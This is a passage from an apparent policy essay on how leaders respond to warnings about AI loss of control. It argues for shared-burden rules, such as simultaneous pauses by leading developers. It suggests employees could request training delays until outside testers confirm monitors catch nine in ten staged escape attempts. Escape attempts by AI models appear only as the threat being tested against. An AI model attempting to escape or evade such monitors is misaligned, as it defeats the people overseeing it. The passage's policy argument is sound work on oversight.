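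The pattern is better explained if leaders respond when the remedy is ready and the burden is shared, and hesitate when one company or country has to bear the burden of protecting everyone. Three warnings are too few to establish this, especially since they differed in many other ways. But it suggests that people who want action on loss of control should work as hard on sharing the burden as on proving the danger, for example through a rule that makes every leading developer pause at the same threshold.

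Warners could also make it easier to tell whether decision-makers are reluctant to act or confused about what to do. The employees who spoke to Mills could have asked both companies to delay their next training runs for three months, until outside testers had confirmed that monitors could catch nine in ten staged escape attempts, and included an estimate of the cost. Executives might still have refused, but they would have had to explain why the safeguard was not worth that cost.
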